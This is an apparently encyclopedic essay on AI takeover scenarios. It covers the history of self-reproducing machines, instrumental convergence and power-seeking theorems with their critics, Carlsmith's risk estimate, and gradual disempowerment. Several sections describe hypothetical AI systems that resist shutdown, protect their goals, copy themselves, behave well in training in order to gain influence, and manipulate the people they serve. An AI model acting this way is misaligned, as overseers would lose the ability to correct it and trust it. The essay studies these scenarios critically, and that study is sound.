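# Whether AI that outperforms humans would reproduce itself and displace human control

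## What the scenario claims and where it came from

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems replace people in making the decisions that determine the world's future. In one long-discussed version, machines surpass people at nearly every task and become able to copy themselves, design better versions of themselves, and build the chips, robots and power supplies they depend on, all without human help. At some point, people lose the ability to correct, restrain or shut down the machines, a situation researchers call loss of control.

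It is tempting to accept or reject this scenario whole. But it joins at least six claims, and evidence for one of them may say little about the next:

1. Machines will outperform people at most tasks.
2. Machines will be able to copy themselves as software, from one computer to another.
3. Machines will be able to build successors more capable than themselves.
4. Machines will be able to reproduce physically, including the chips, robots, power supplies and factories they depend on.
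5. Machines would use these abilities against human wishes.
6. People could not stop them.

If an AI system did every office task better than any employee, that would not show that the other five claims are true. Suppose a firm has such a system, which keeps the accounts, drafts the contracts, writes the software and designs the products. Technicians replace failed parts in its data centre, other workers repair the grid that powers it, and factories with thousands of staff make its chips. Without these people, the system would stop. It may also have no way to copy itself elsewhere, and it may do exactly what the firm wants.

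Loss of control also doesn't require all six. People might still build and power every machine but be unable in practice to switch them off, because too much depends on them.

A modern AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers (often many billions) that it learned in training. Weights are stored as files, so anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run a copy. Some developers publish their models' weights, and these open-weight models can be run without permission. A model alone only turns an input into an output. An agent is a model connected to tools and software, called its harness, that let it carry out many steps towards a goal, such as running commands or writing and testing a program. Worries about an AI system copying itself are about agents, since a model alone cannot move a file.

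An AI system's capability is what it can do if it tries, and its propensity is what it tries to do. If researchers instruct an agent to copy itself and it succeeds, they learn that it can, but almost nothing about what it would do unasked. Copying, building successors and physical reproduction depend on capability, while acting against human wishes depends on propensity and often involves misalignment, a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. A system can be misaligned without being malicious or conscious.

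### Reproduction and loss of control

The phrase "self-replicating AI" covers three things that have little in common beyond the name.

The simplest form of self-reproduction is software replication, in which an agent sets up a working copy of a model on another computer. The copy is no smarter than the original, and it needs an existing computer. In a more demanding form, autonomous replication and adaptation, the agent keeps replicating without human help, finding its own computing power and adjusting to obstacles.

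Building successors is a different task, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable systems, which in turn build still more capable ones. This takes research and a great deal of computing power, and all of it could happen inside a company, with the company's approval and without any AI escaping.

The scenario also includes physical reproduction, in which machines make more machines. The end point of this process is self-sufficient AI, meaning systems and infrastructure that could survive and grow indefinitely if no humans were left.

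*From Idea to Reality*, a chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines, credits the first computer experiments with self-copying software to Nils Aall Barricelli, who began them in Princeton in 1953. He filled a strip of squares in the computer's memory with whole numbers. In his basic scheme, each number copied itself some squares to the left or right at every step, and a collision between two copies produced a new number, a mutation. In later versions, numbers depended on one another to copy, and clusters formed that competed and evolved. But Barricelli had written the ability to copy into the rules from the start. Software can copy itself without being intelligent or threatening anyone's control over the computer it runs on.

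Humans can lose control to machines in two ways. Machines can seize power from people who are trying to keep it, or people can gradually hand over decisions because the machines decide better or more cheaply, until taking the decisions back is no longer practical.

*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) reprinted a well-known description of the handover by Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician whose bombs killed three people over 17 years. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, called the bombings criminally insane but saw some merit in the passage. Kaczynski thought people might drift into such dependence on machines that turning them off "would amount to suicide". He did not expect machines to seize control or people to surrender it willingly. He also described an outcome in which a small elite keeps control of the machines and no longer needs anyone else. That would be a disaster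 for most people, but not a loss of human control in the sense used above.

Propensity matters much more for a seizure than for a handover. A handover could run its course with machines that never disobey an instruction.

### From Butler to von Neumann

In June 1863, Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, set out most of the idea in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press of Christchurch published under the pen name Cellarius. He applied Darwin's theory, published less than four years earlier, to watches and steam engines, and concluded that people were creating their own successors. He also saw that the main obstacle was machines' need for people to feed them, repair them and above all make more of them. Until machines grew reproductive organs of their own, he wrote, they would remain "entirely dependent upon man".

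Butler took some comfort from this. He expected machines to treat people kindly, much as people treat horses and dogs, because the machines could not do without them. But he did not think this dependence would keep humans in control. More people were spending their lives tending machines every day, and he wrote that the machines would in time hold "the real supremacy" over the world. His letter therefore already describes a gradual handover, which could happen before machines were able to reproduce physically. He proposed destroying every machine at once, and added that if this proved impossible, human servitude had already begun.

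It is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant any of this. Two years later, in the same newspaper, he presented machines as extensions of the human body rather than as a competing species. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), he returned to the idea that machines might reproduce, this time collectively in mixed groups. This is closer to how an industrial economy works, where hardly any machine makes copies of itself, but many kinds of machines and people together produce all the others.

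Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, told BBC radio listeners in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951) that they should expect machines to take control at some stage, in the way Butler's novel *Erewhon* describes. His reasons concerned minds rather than manufacturing. Machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another.

In lectures in 1948 and 1949, the Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine could make another machine as complicated as itself. Living things plainly produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and he wanted to know how. There is a decent argument that a machine could not do the same. A machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes, and a machine that builds another must apparently contain a full description of the other, plus rules for putting it together,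 so each generation should be simpler than the one before.

His answer appears in von Neumann (1966), *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, which an editor completed after his death. Imagine a machine floating in a container with a practically unlimited supply of parts. The parts come in about a dozen simple kinds: rigid girders, muscle-like pieces that contract, pieces that weld or cut, and switching elements that process signals. Write φ(X) for a coded description of any machine X, itself a chain of such parts. The floating machine has three units:

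- A, a constructor. Given φ(X), it builds X from the loose parts and uses up the description as it goes.
- B, a copier. Given φ(X), it uses up that description and produces two.
- C, a controller. It starts B, then starts A on one of the two descriptions, then ties the spare description to the new machine and cuts the pair loose.

Supplied with φ(X), the combination A + B + C turns out X with φ(X) attached. Nothing prevents X from being A + B + C itself, and then:

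(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) produces (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C)

The machine has reproduced, including its instructions, though none of its three units can reproduce alone. The parent has used up its own description, but the editor points out that if B made one more copy, both parent and offspring would be complete. As *From Idea to Reality* explains, the apparent regress disappears because the machine uses its description in two ways: A follows it as instructions, and B copies it without interpreting it.

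Von Neumann then added a fourth unit, D, which could be any machine at all. Given the description φ(A + B + C + D), the system makes D along with a copy of itself. A random change to the description of D passes to the offspring, while a change to the description of A, B or C usually leaves the offspring sterile. The scheme therefore allows inheritable mutations, which can produce machines more complicated than their parents. He concluded that construction degenerates below some minimum number of parts and can become "explosive" above it. He guessed that the minimum was in the millions but said he had no good estimate.

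This is a strong result about logic, since it shows that no principle prevents a machine from making another that is as capable as itself or more capable. It is a much weaker result about engineering, as von Neumann acknowledged. He said that by taking the parts as given, he had thrown "half of the problem out the window", possibly the more important half. He also put off the question of fuel and energy. *From Idea to Reality* adds that the design includes no self-maintenance, so damage from outside could easily disable it. His most detailed version, set on an endless grid of squares that can each be in one of 29 states, was unfinished when he died in 1957. One machine with its description would fill about 200,000 squares, and the first computer implementation, somewhat simplified, appeared only in 1995.

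In engineering, closure is the share of its parts, materials and processes that a self-reproducing system can supply for itself. Von Neumann's automaton did all of its own assembly but supplied none of its parts, a gap that a NASA factory study tried to fill in 1980. In present-day AI, a model's weights resemble his description φ much more than the whole machine, and in principle they are no harder to copy than any other large file. The closest equivalent to his constructor A is the semiconductor industry together with the power grid, both of which people run.

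### From Good to the Asilomar principles

Irving John Good, a British statistician, linked outperforming people to building successors in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). He considered a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and he expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The machine's superiority at design follows from the definition and needs no further evidence, but a machine that is better at only *most* tasks might not be better at AI research. The argument also covers only the design of machines, not their manufacture.

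Good favoured building an ultraintelligent machine early because he thought human survival depended on it. He also thought it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote the passage in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*. The explosion argument does not address whether the machine would be docile, which is a question of propensity.

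By 1988 Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had combined these ideas. He wrote that machines would sooner or later know enough to handle their own "maintenance, reproduction, and self-improvement without help", and that culture could then evolve independently of human biology. He did not regard this as a catastrophe. He treated knowledge as the missing ingredient, whereas von Neumann had left out parts and energy. In a later book, which Joy quotes, Moravec described how robots might displace humans without attacking them. In a completely free market, robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space until biological humans could no longer afford the necessities of life. He acknowledged that governments could delay this, perhaps for a long time, by taxing the robots' output to support people.

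Joy put the danger in self-replication, writing that one robot can become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He extended the worry to engineered organisms and molecule-sized machines. By 2030 he expected computers a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which seemed to him enough to make an intelligent robot possible. From there he thought it "only a small step" to robots that make evolved copies of themselves. This is the weakest part of his argument, because that step includes everything von Neumann had set aside, and more computing power does not by itself provide a chip factory or a mine.

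In January 2017, AI researchers and others met in Asilomar, California, at a conference that CSER (2017), a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, described as a gathering of AI leaders. The conference produced the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles*. Principle 22 calls for strict safety and control measures on systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in ways that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity. An idea from a facetious letter had become a proposed rule for an industry. The rule contains no forecast, and read literally, it does not cover an agent that copies itself without having been designed to do so.

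### Timescales

Butler's timescale was "the course of ages". In a passage that Kirkus Reviews quoted in 1988, Moravec expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years. About a decade later, in *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, he still put the wait at less than fifty years. Joy's date was thirty years away when he wrote and is now four years away.

How soon people expect AI to reproduce itself depends on the kind of reproduction they mean. People who worry about software replication tend to expect it within months or a few years, since the computers and the files already exist. Estimates for AI systems that do most of the work on their own successors are usually in years. Estimates for physical independence, with chips, robots and power plants that need no human labor, are more often in decades, though some people expect very capable AI to shorten that considerably.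 Many published forecasts give a date only for when machines will outperform people, and a reader who treats it as the date of a takeover is assuming that the other five claims are also true.

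## Arguments that capable machines would seek power

People who expect machines to act against human wishes usually argue that pursuing even a harmless goal could give a machine reason to do so.

*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a March 2008 talk to AI researchers, considers a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it can't play chess when it is off. It also has a reason to acquire more space, time, energy and matter, which would help with almost any goal, and its goal gives it no reason to care whom it hurts. Steve Omohundro expected such a robot to break into other machines and copy itself, and in general to behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the paper behind the talk, he called these tendencies drives and wrote that they would be present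 "unless explicitly counteracted". However, he thought it hopeless to try to stop such systems from improving themselves, since they would treat any barrier as another problem to solve.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom split the argument into two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that, in principle, how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be, meaning the goals it pursues for their own sake. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A system could be superb at all of these and have counting the grains of sand on a beach as its only final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate goals would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue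 them. Bostrom listed five: staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals, thinking better, having better technology and gaining resources. An agent with the first two goals would have reason to resist correction, because people correct a machine by switching it off or changing its goals.

Bostrom thought that keeping its goal would matter more to a software agent than surviving. A program that can copy itself exactly loses little when one copy stops, if another carries on with the same goal. An agent could therefore have a reason to copy itself even if it placed no value on its own existence. Bostrom also expected a superintelligence without rivals to send out self-replicating spacecraft, since one successful launch would eventually bring in the resources of many planets.

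Put in full, the argument about any particular agent needs five premises:

1. The agent has a goal that extends into the future.
2. It makes plans, and it understands the world well enough to see how a shutdown, a change of goal or a lack of resources would affect them.
3. Staying on, keeping its goal and gaining resources would help it reach the goal.
4. The help is worth the cost and the risk of getting it.
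5. Nothing else that it cares about outweighs the help, such as an aversion to overruling people.

The first two premises describe one kind of system, and developers could build others. The third premise is the convergence claim, which is plausible because few long-term goals would be easier for an agent to achieve if it were switched off. Most of the disagreement is about the last two premises.

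Bostrom limited his claim that capable agents would seek resources. An agent may not find gathering them worthwhile if it has no easy way to do so, or if it is surrounded by rivals of similar power. His most striking examples assume a superintelligence that has no rivals and gives up nothing to gather resources. In one, an agent has met its goal of making 32 paperclips but could use more resources to count them again and again, because each check makes it slightly more certain that it succeeded. But if getting those resources means giving up anything the agent cares about, it soon stops checking.

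On the fifth premise, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare a power-seeking AI to a state. A state that seeks power need not destroy all its competitors, since it may also care at least modestly about the welfare of people elsewhere. A modest concern for people might restrain an AI system in the same way. That concern might prevent extinction without leaving people in charge, as the history of empires suggests.

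The claim that capable agents would preserve their goals is also disputed. Omohundro allowed for exceptions, such as an agent that adds a desire for retaliation to its goals and tells its enemies in order to deter them. Southan, Ward and Semler make a more basic objection in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that being good at choosing means to one's ends doesn't require keeping those ends. One reply, quoted on the paper's LessWrong page, is that an AI system might judge every future moment by its current values, which would give it a reason to protect them. The person replying expects developers to build such systems, arguing that people are roughly like this and that nobody has a good plan for very useful AI that isn't. If that's right, goal preservation is likely in some designs, but rationality alone doesn't guarantee it, so showing it requires evidence about those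 designs.

### The power-seeking theorem

Omohundro and Bostrom wrote of "almost all" or "a wide range" of goals without a way to count them. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) supplied a way to do so. It uses Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions, and each action leads to each next state with a fixed probability. A reward function assigns a number to every state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

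Suppose an agent can either let someone shut it down, which leads to one permanent outcome, or stay on and steer towards any of three others. Suppose also that the values of all four outcomes are drawn independently from the same distribution. Each outcome then has the same chance of being the best, so shutdown is best only one time in four. An optimal agent stays on the other three times, even if it has no fear of death. If staying on led to 99 outcomes, shutdown would be best only one time in a hundred.

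The proof also works without random draws. The numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the 4 in six of them. Swapping shutdown's number with A's in each of those six gives an arrangement in which A is best, and the same goes for B and C, so staying on is best in 18 of the 24. This holds for any four different numbers. Turner and colleagues proved a general version for agents that maximize their average reward over the long run. Roughly, if the lasting outcomes available after one choice include a copy of those available after another, plus some extra, then the first choice is optimal for most rearrangements of any reward function. In Pac-Man, for instance, when one move means immediate death and others leave thousands of possible futures open, avoiding death is optimal for most reward functions, even though hardly any of them resemble the game's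 real score.

They also defined power as, with some adjustments, the average over many reward functions of the best result the agent can get from its current state. If the value of each outcome is drawn independently and evenly between 0 and 1, an agent whose only possible outcome is shutdown can expect 1/2, while an agent that can pick the best of three outcomes can expect 3/4.

Power here means having options, and an agent's preference for staying on does not by itself amount to taking control. Outcomes A, B and C might all leave people entirely free. Turner and colleagues wrote that they did not yet understand formally when seeking power in their sense would take power away from others.

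The paper itself states two further limits. The theorem covers optimal policies, but trained systems are rarely optimal in complicated environments. It also counts every arrangement of rewards as equally relevant, although designers try to choose good ones. If four years of commercial training succeeded in making a system accept shutdown, the one-in-four figure would not apply to that system, because its training would not have been a random draw.

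Turner and Tadepalli answered the first objection in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They replaced optimality with a weaker property, retargetability. A way of making decisions is retargetable if changing a setting, such as the reward function, redirects it from one outcome to another. When more outcomes require power than don't, most settings point a retargetable agent at outcomes that require it. This applies to any agent whose choices depend on the expected value of outcomes. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the result to trained systems, which tend to seek power for most reward functions insofar as they optimize the reward they were trained on. Whether a given model optimizes that reward is an empirical question. The second objection still applies, because what is true for most possible settings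 may not be true for most of the settings developers would choose.

The theorem also weakens when outcomes depend on chance. In the four-outcome example, if staying on leads to A, B or C at random, with equal odds, the agent can't choose among them. It must compare the value of shutdown with the average value of the other three. If the values come from a symmetric distribution, shutdown is better half the time, and the tendency to stay on disappears.

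In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to study agents with randomly chosen desires. Even these agents have some biases, including one towards keeping their desires, as Bostrom had conjectured, and one towards choices that leave less to chance. The biases conflict for plans that gather power. An early choice that opens up more later choices belongs to more possible plans, which favors it, but those plans are also less predictable, which counts against it. Gallow does not know which bias would be stronger in a particular decision. This damages the argument for power-seeking more than it may seem to, because seizing power from people who resist is unusually unpredictable.

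In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Tarsney finds at least some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but argues that the claim may not have much predictive use. Whether a large sum of money or a large data centre gives an agent more power, for example, often depends on the agent's goals. This is less of a problem for an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, which would be useful for almost any goal. The argument is therefore least useful for predicting the behaviour of weak systems, which researchers can study safely, and most useful for systems strong enough that a wrong prediction would matter a great deal.

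David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, is more sceptical. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he argues that the leading theorems face five challenges. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he extends the criticism to the leading defences of instrumental convergence. He holds that the argument for catastrophe rests on a strong version of the thesis, and that none of these defences establishes one strong enough. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin holds that the argument also needs an account of what it is to promote a goal, and that the existing accounts are inadequate for this purpose.

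It is easy to accept the weak version of the argument, that many goals give an agent some reason to gain some resources. The strong version, that such an agent would try to disempower humanity, needs much more support, and no theorem so far comes close to proving it. But critics have not shown that trained systems would be safe. If the mathematics leaves the question open, researchers will have to settle it with evidence about how real models behave.

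### The argument from natural selection

Bostrom's argument applies to machines however they come into being. In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, offered another that depends on how they develop. As Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, summarize it, natural selection doesn't need DNA or living cells. It needs only the three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out:

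- individuals vary
- some variants survive and reproduce more than others
- offspring inherit the difference

Hendrycks argued that AI systems in a competitive economy will meet the three conditions for natural selection: there will be many systems, some will do better than others, and developers will copy features of the successful ones. Natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures, with altruism confined to special cases such as helping relatives or returning favors, so he expected it to produce selfish machines.

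Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argued in 2019 that intelligent machines need not have a drive to dominate. They said that people have such drives because they evolved, while machines designed by engineers have no such history. This is a good reply to the claim that intelligence brings ambition with it. It doesn't address Bostrom's argument that a machine with no drive for power would still seek it as a means to something else, or Hendrycks's argument that the development of AI is itself a kind of evolution.

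Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development is Darwinian in the minimal sense. But they point out that processes can be more or less Darwinian, and that AI development is a marginal case in several respects. In standard natural selection, variation comes from small accidental changes, and offspring inherit from a few parents. AI developers make large deliberate changes and borrow improvements from one another, which makes lines of descent hard to separate. Even software that copies itself may not evolve much. Most computer viruses don't, because they spread at different rates but have no source of mutations.

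The biggest difference, in their view, is that intelligent people do the selecting. They compare it to domestication, in which only the fittest may survive but the breeder decides what counts as fit, which can mean being docile. Likewise, they argue, companies may compete ruthlessly to make obedient, harmless products if that is what customers want.

The comparison with domestication seems right but incomplete, because breeders can only select for what they can observe. Carlsmith (2021) notes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that machine learning searches for systems that do well on some measure of behavior, while nobody directly controls or fully understands their objectives. A customer who picks the most obedient-looking of ten agents has selected for looking obedient. An agent that looks obedient will usually be obedient, but occasionally it may not be.

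Boudry and Friederich concede that the danger would be grave if superintelligent AI systems "end up 'going feral'", competing and reproducing with no human supervision, because systems that resist being switched off would then outlast the others. Selection is therefore a weak explanation of why machines would leave human control in the first place, but a much better reason to expect their behavior to worsen if they had already left it and could replicate on their own.

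### The analogy with other species

A common reason to think machines would succeed if they sought power is that humans did. Humans and their livestock make up more than 96 percent of the mass of all mammals, according to Boudry and Friederich, who credit intelligence, especially collective intelligence, rather than strength or speed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the term "gorilla problem" for the worry that human survival could come to depend on more intelligent machines, as the survival of gorillas now depends on humans.

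Carlsmith finds the analogy suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled the fate of mice. A single human without education or tools would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, so much of the power that seems to come from intelligence comes from accumulated culture and technology. People also have considerable influence over how they build machines, which chimpanzees never had over how humans evolved.

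*Will malign AI agents control the future?*, a page the research group AI Impacts last updated in February 2023, also concludes that the argument as it stands isn't valid, though a valid version might be possible, because intelligence doesn't generally go with dominance among animals. AI Impacts adds that people don't seem to lose power by owning software that is far better than they are at something. For example, a chess program that beats its owner every time has no influence over what the owner does next.

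These objections are strong against the idea that greater intelligence alone leads to control, but weaker when machines can use the culture and technology that people have already built. Carlsmith observes that AI systems could also form groups and develop technology, and that copies of one system might coordinate far better than people do. The chess program, by contrast, has no plans and no access to anything. The analogy therefore gives much more reason to worry about many capable agents with broad access to the economy than about one very clever program on one computer.

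Carlsmith treats getting power as a serious further step beyond seeking it, and he stresses that a machine can outperform humans without being capable of everything. Such a machine would need computing power, money, and either robots or people willing to work for it. It would also have to avoid detection while building things that are hard to hide, and its hacking would have to beat the defences of the time, which other AI systems may be helping to run.

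### Carlsmith's estimate

In a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, Joseph Carlsmith put a probability on each step of the argument. The argument concerns systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what gaining power over people would achieve. In his argument, a catastrophe by 2070 requires six things to happen, and the probability of each assumes that the earlier ones have happened.

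| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
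| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The total was about 5 percent. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised it to more than 10 percent, giving only the new total.

He gave his lowest figures to the third and fifth premises. He put the third at 40 percent because he could imagine alignment being manageable in practice. Selecting strongly against visible power-seeking in training might do much to prevent it, and ordinary testing should expose many problems before deployment. On the fifth, he noted that $1 trillion is roughly the damage of six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of disempowering everyone. He expected serious failures to prompt recalls, laws and international agreements, as nuclear accidents did. But he also thought that a world that had already let the damage reach that scale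 would be in poor shape to recover.

Multiplying the premises' probabilities makes the estimate look more certain than it is. Each premise has to be judged as if all the earlier ones were true, which is difficult, and a reader who pictures today's world when judging the fifth premise will probably put the number too low. People are also reluctant to assign very high probabilities, so splitting an argument into more premises tends to lower the estimate. Carlsmith tried a version with only three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. This is a weak check because he was already used to the longer version and had tried to keep his numbers consistent.

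Small changes to the premises' probabilities also compound. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five raises the result to 12 percent, and subtracting ten from each lowers it to less than 2 percent. Few people could be confident that their own estimates were accurate to within ten points. Carlsmith's low and high guesses gave results from about 1 percent to about 40 percent, and he admitted that his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent, depending partly on his mood. Anyone who now regards the first two premises as settled would get about 10 percent from the other four without changing any judgment about danger.

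Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are far more certain, and called their 2025 book about superintelligent machines *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In Carlsmith's framework, granting the first two premises and assigning 95 percent to each of the others gives a product of only 81 percent, so their view takes even more confidence than that. Near-certainty requires that instrumental convergence hold in the strong form that Thorstad says nobody has established, and that human efforts at correction almost never succeed. Those claims could be true, but the theorem and the species analogy don't support anything like that confidence.

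Carlsmith's figure is, if anything, a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking machines, because such a machine could cause a catastrophe even if some of the premises were false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. The figure also excludes catastrophes in which AI gives the wrong people too much power, and those in which misaligned systems do terrible damage without seeking power.

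## Arguments that control could pass to machines gradually

The gradual handover Kaczynski described does not depend on machines seeking power, whereas Carlsmith's argument does. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in detail in *Gradual Disempowerment* that such a handover could happen without any sudden jump in AI ability, and even if every AI system does what its owner asks.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because people deliberately put pressure on them by voting, boycotting and striking. But they think that institutions' need for human labour and thought may matter more. Economies, states and cultures can't function without these, so they have to keep people alive, fairly capable and willing to cooperate. This need is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

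In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 percent of economic output, and labour's share of output has stayed near 60 percent for over a century. People can buy coffee because others find it worthwhile to grow, ship and brew it, and they can pay for it mainly because someone else wants their work. When earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, workers moved to others. If AI systems did nearly all mental work better and more cheaply, workers might have few tasks left to move to. Firms that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to firms that didn't. Fewer people would train for jobs they expected machines to take, so machines would take those jobs sooner.

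States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. To compete with one another, many states have had to educate their people and give them political rights. Even a dictator needs human police, who can refuse an order or stand aside during an uprising. Automated security forces would weaken that check, and better surveillance could let a government stop a protest before it grew.

Ideas have always needed human attention to spread, which limits how much harm they can do. A movement that ruined everyone who joined it would run out of members. If AI systems can also write, spread and respond to ideas, a harmful idea could outlast the people it harms. Kulveit and colleagues give an early example of machines helping to spread a personality, though it did little harm. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot began to show a moody, sometimes hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations,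 journalists wrote about them, and the stories entered the training data of later models. A model from another company, Llama 3.1 405B, would adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

Each of these spheres can correct the others, as when a government regulates an industry, but an industry can also influence the government. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape public policy and public attitudes, and a company that profits from replacing workers could do the same. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people stay prosperous but direct less and less of what happens, and a worse one. The worse outcome resembles Moravec's free market, in which machines outbid people for the necessities of life.

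### From taxing wages to taxing machines

Suppose a government gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages, and firms then begin to automate. The table below follows the argument of Kulveit and colleagues from that point as a chain of steps. The last column lists measures that would break the chain, including both their proposals and others.

| What happens | What it changes | How people could break the chain |
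|---|---|---|
| Firms replace employees with AI systems | Wages become a small share of national income | Require or subsidize human work in key sectors |
| The government taxes automated firms to make up for lost wage taxes | Its revenue no longer depends on citizens' skills or cooperation | Give citizens their own shares in the firms |
| The government pays citizens an income | They depend on it more than it depends on them | Make the income a right that no government can withdraw from its critics |
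| The government automates its offices, courts and police | Strikes, protests and refusals to obey lose their force | Keep people in the posts where refusal matters |
| Elections continue, but ignoring voters costs the government little | Citizens lose influence without losing the vote | Strengthen courts and elections before this point |

Oil states give some evidence of what happens when a government stops needing taxpayers. Political scientists call a country that lives on income such as oil revenue a rentier state, and Kulveit and colleagues cite work arguing that these governments become more independent of their citizens. This is only a tendency, since Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, although it also taxes wages heavily. The comparison is also incomplete because every oil state still needs human officials and soldiers, so there is not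 yet an example of how a government behaves when it needs neither taxpayers nor troops.

Nothing in the chain forces a country from one row to the next, but competition puts a country that stops at a disadvantage. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because firms will want to evade them and countries that adopt them may fall behind countries that don't. The size of that disadvantage therefore matters a great deal, but Tom Davidson complains that the argument is too abstract to show how large it would be. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes he wrote after a couple of days with the paper, he considers concrete harms, such as an economy that no longer grows food, and doubts that the pressure would be strong enough to cause them.

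Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the people in such scenarios hardly react. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues describe many feedback loops that speed up the loss of influence but none that slow it down, as strikes, new parties or a change in public attitudes might. Their answer is that companies would use their growing wealth to shape policy and opinion, which makes resistance harder. That may be true, but resistance would still be possible, and people losing their incomes have a strong motive to organize. Jedlička thinks instead that the expectation of very powerful AI could itself cause major social conflict, perhaps before such AI exists.

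### Christiano's earlier version

In 2019 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a similar gradual loss of control in *What failure looks like*, but attributed it to a fault in the machines. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. It is easier to train a system to persuade a voter than to help the voter decide whom to support, and easier to train it to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime. Christiano expected machine learning to widen the gap between progress on easily measured goals and progress on goals that are harder to measure.

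In Christiano's story, police forces create a feeling of security by hiding their failures and suppressing complaints. Investors own shares in ever more profitable companies, but when they try to use the profits to change the world, their advisers manipulate them into believing they have succeeded. For a time, people notice such problems and choose better measures of success. Then the system becomes too complicated for them to correct without more machines, which pursue measurable goals of their own. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper", and he thought there might be no moment when people agreed that something had gone wrong.

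He also described a sudden collapse. Training might produce systems that seek influence, since behaving well during training is a good way to gain it. These systems would make themselves useful until society could no longer recover if many of them failed at once, and a war or a serious cyberattack might then set off the collapse. This is a version of the argument that AI systems would deliberately seek power.

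Christiano describes what might happen if developers fail to build AI systems that try to do what people intend. Kulveit and colleagues argue that building such systems would not be enough. A perfectly faithful AI system that works for a company will help it replace its staff and lobby against regulation, if that is what the company wants. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* likewise treats disempowerment as the baseline even when AI systems are aligned with their users and developers. Better training might solve much of the problem if Christiano is right, but on Kulveit and colleagues' account, people would also have to change the institutions that give the instructions.

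### The case that AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they deny that humans must therefore lose control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people remained in charge of them.

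Their case for slow change is that AI methods can improve very quickly while the products that use them, and the adoption of those products, lag behind. They had earlier compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, in areas such as criminal justice, insurance and child protection, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Mistakes in these areas are costly and hard to foresee. A tool from the health software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the signs it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

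Organizations also take time to change. Factories gained little from electricity until their owners redesigned buildings and working practices around it, nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. Some things can also be learned only in the real world. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers couldn't let them learn through repeated crashes.

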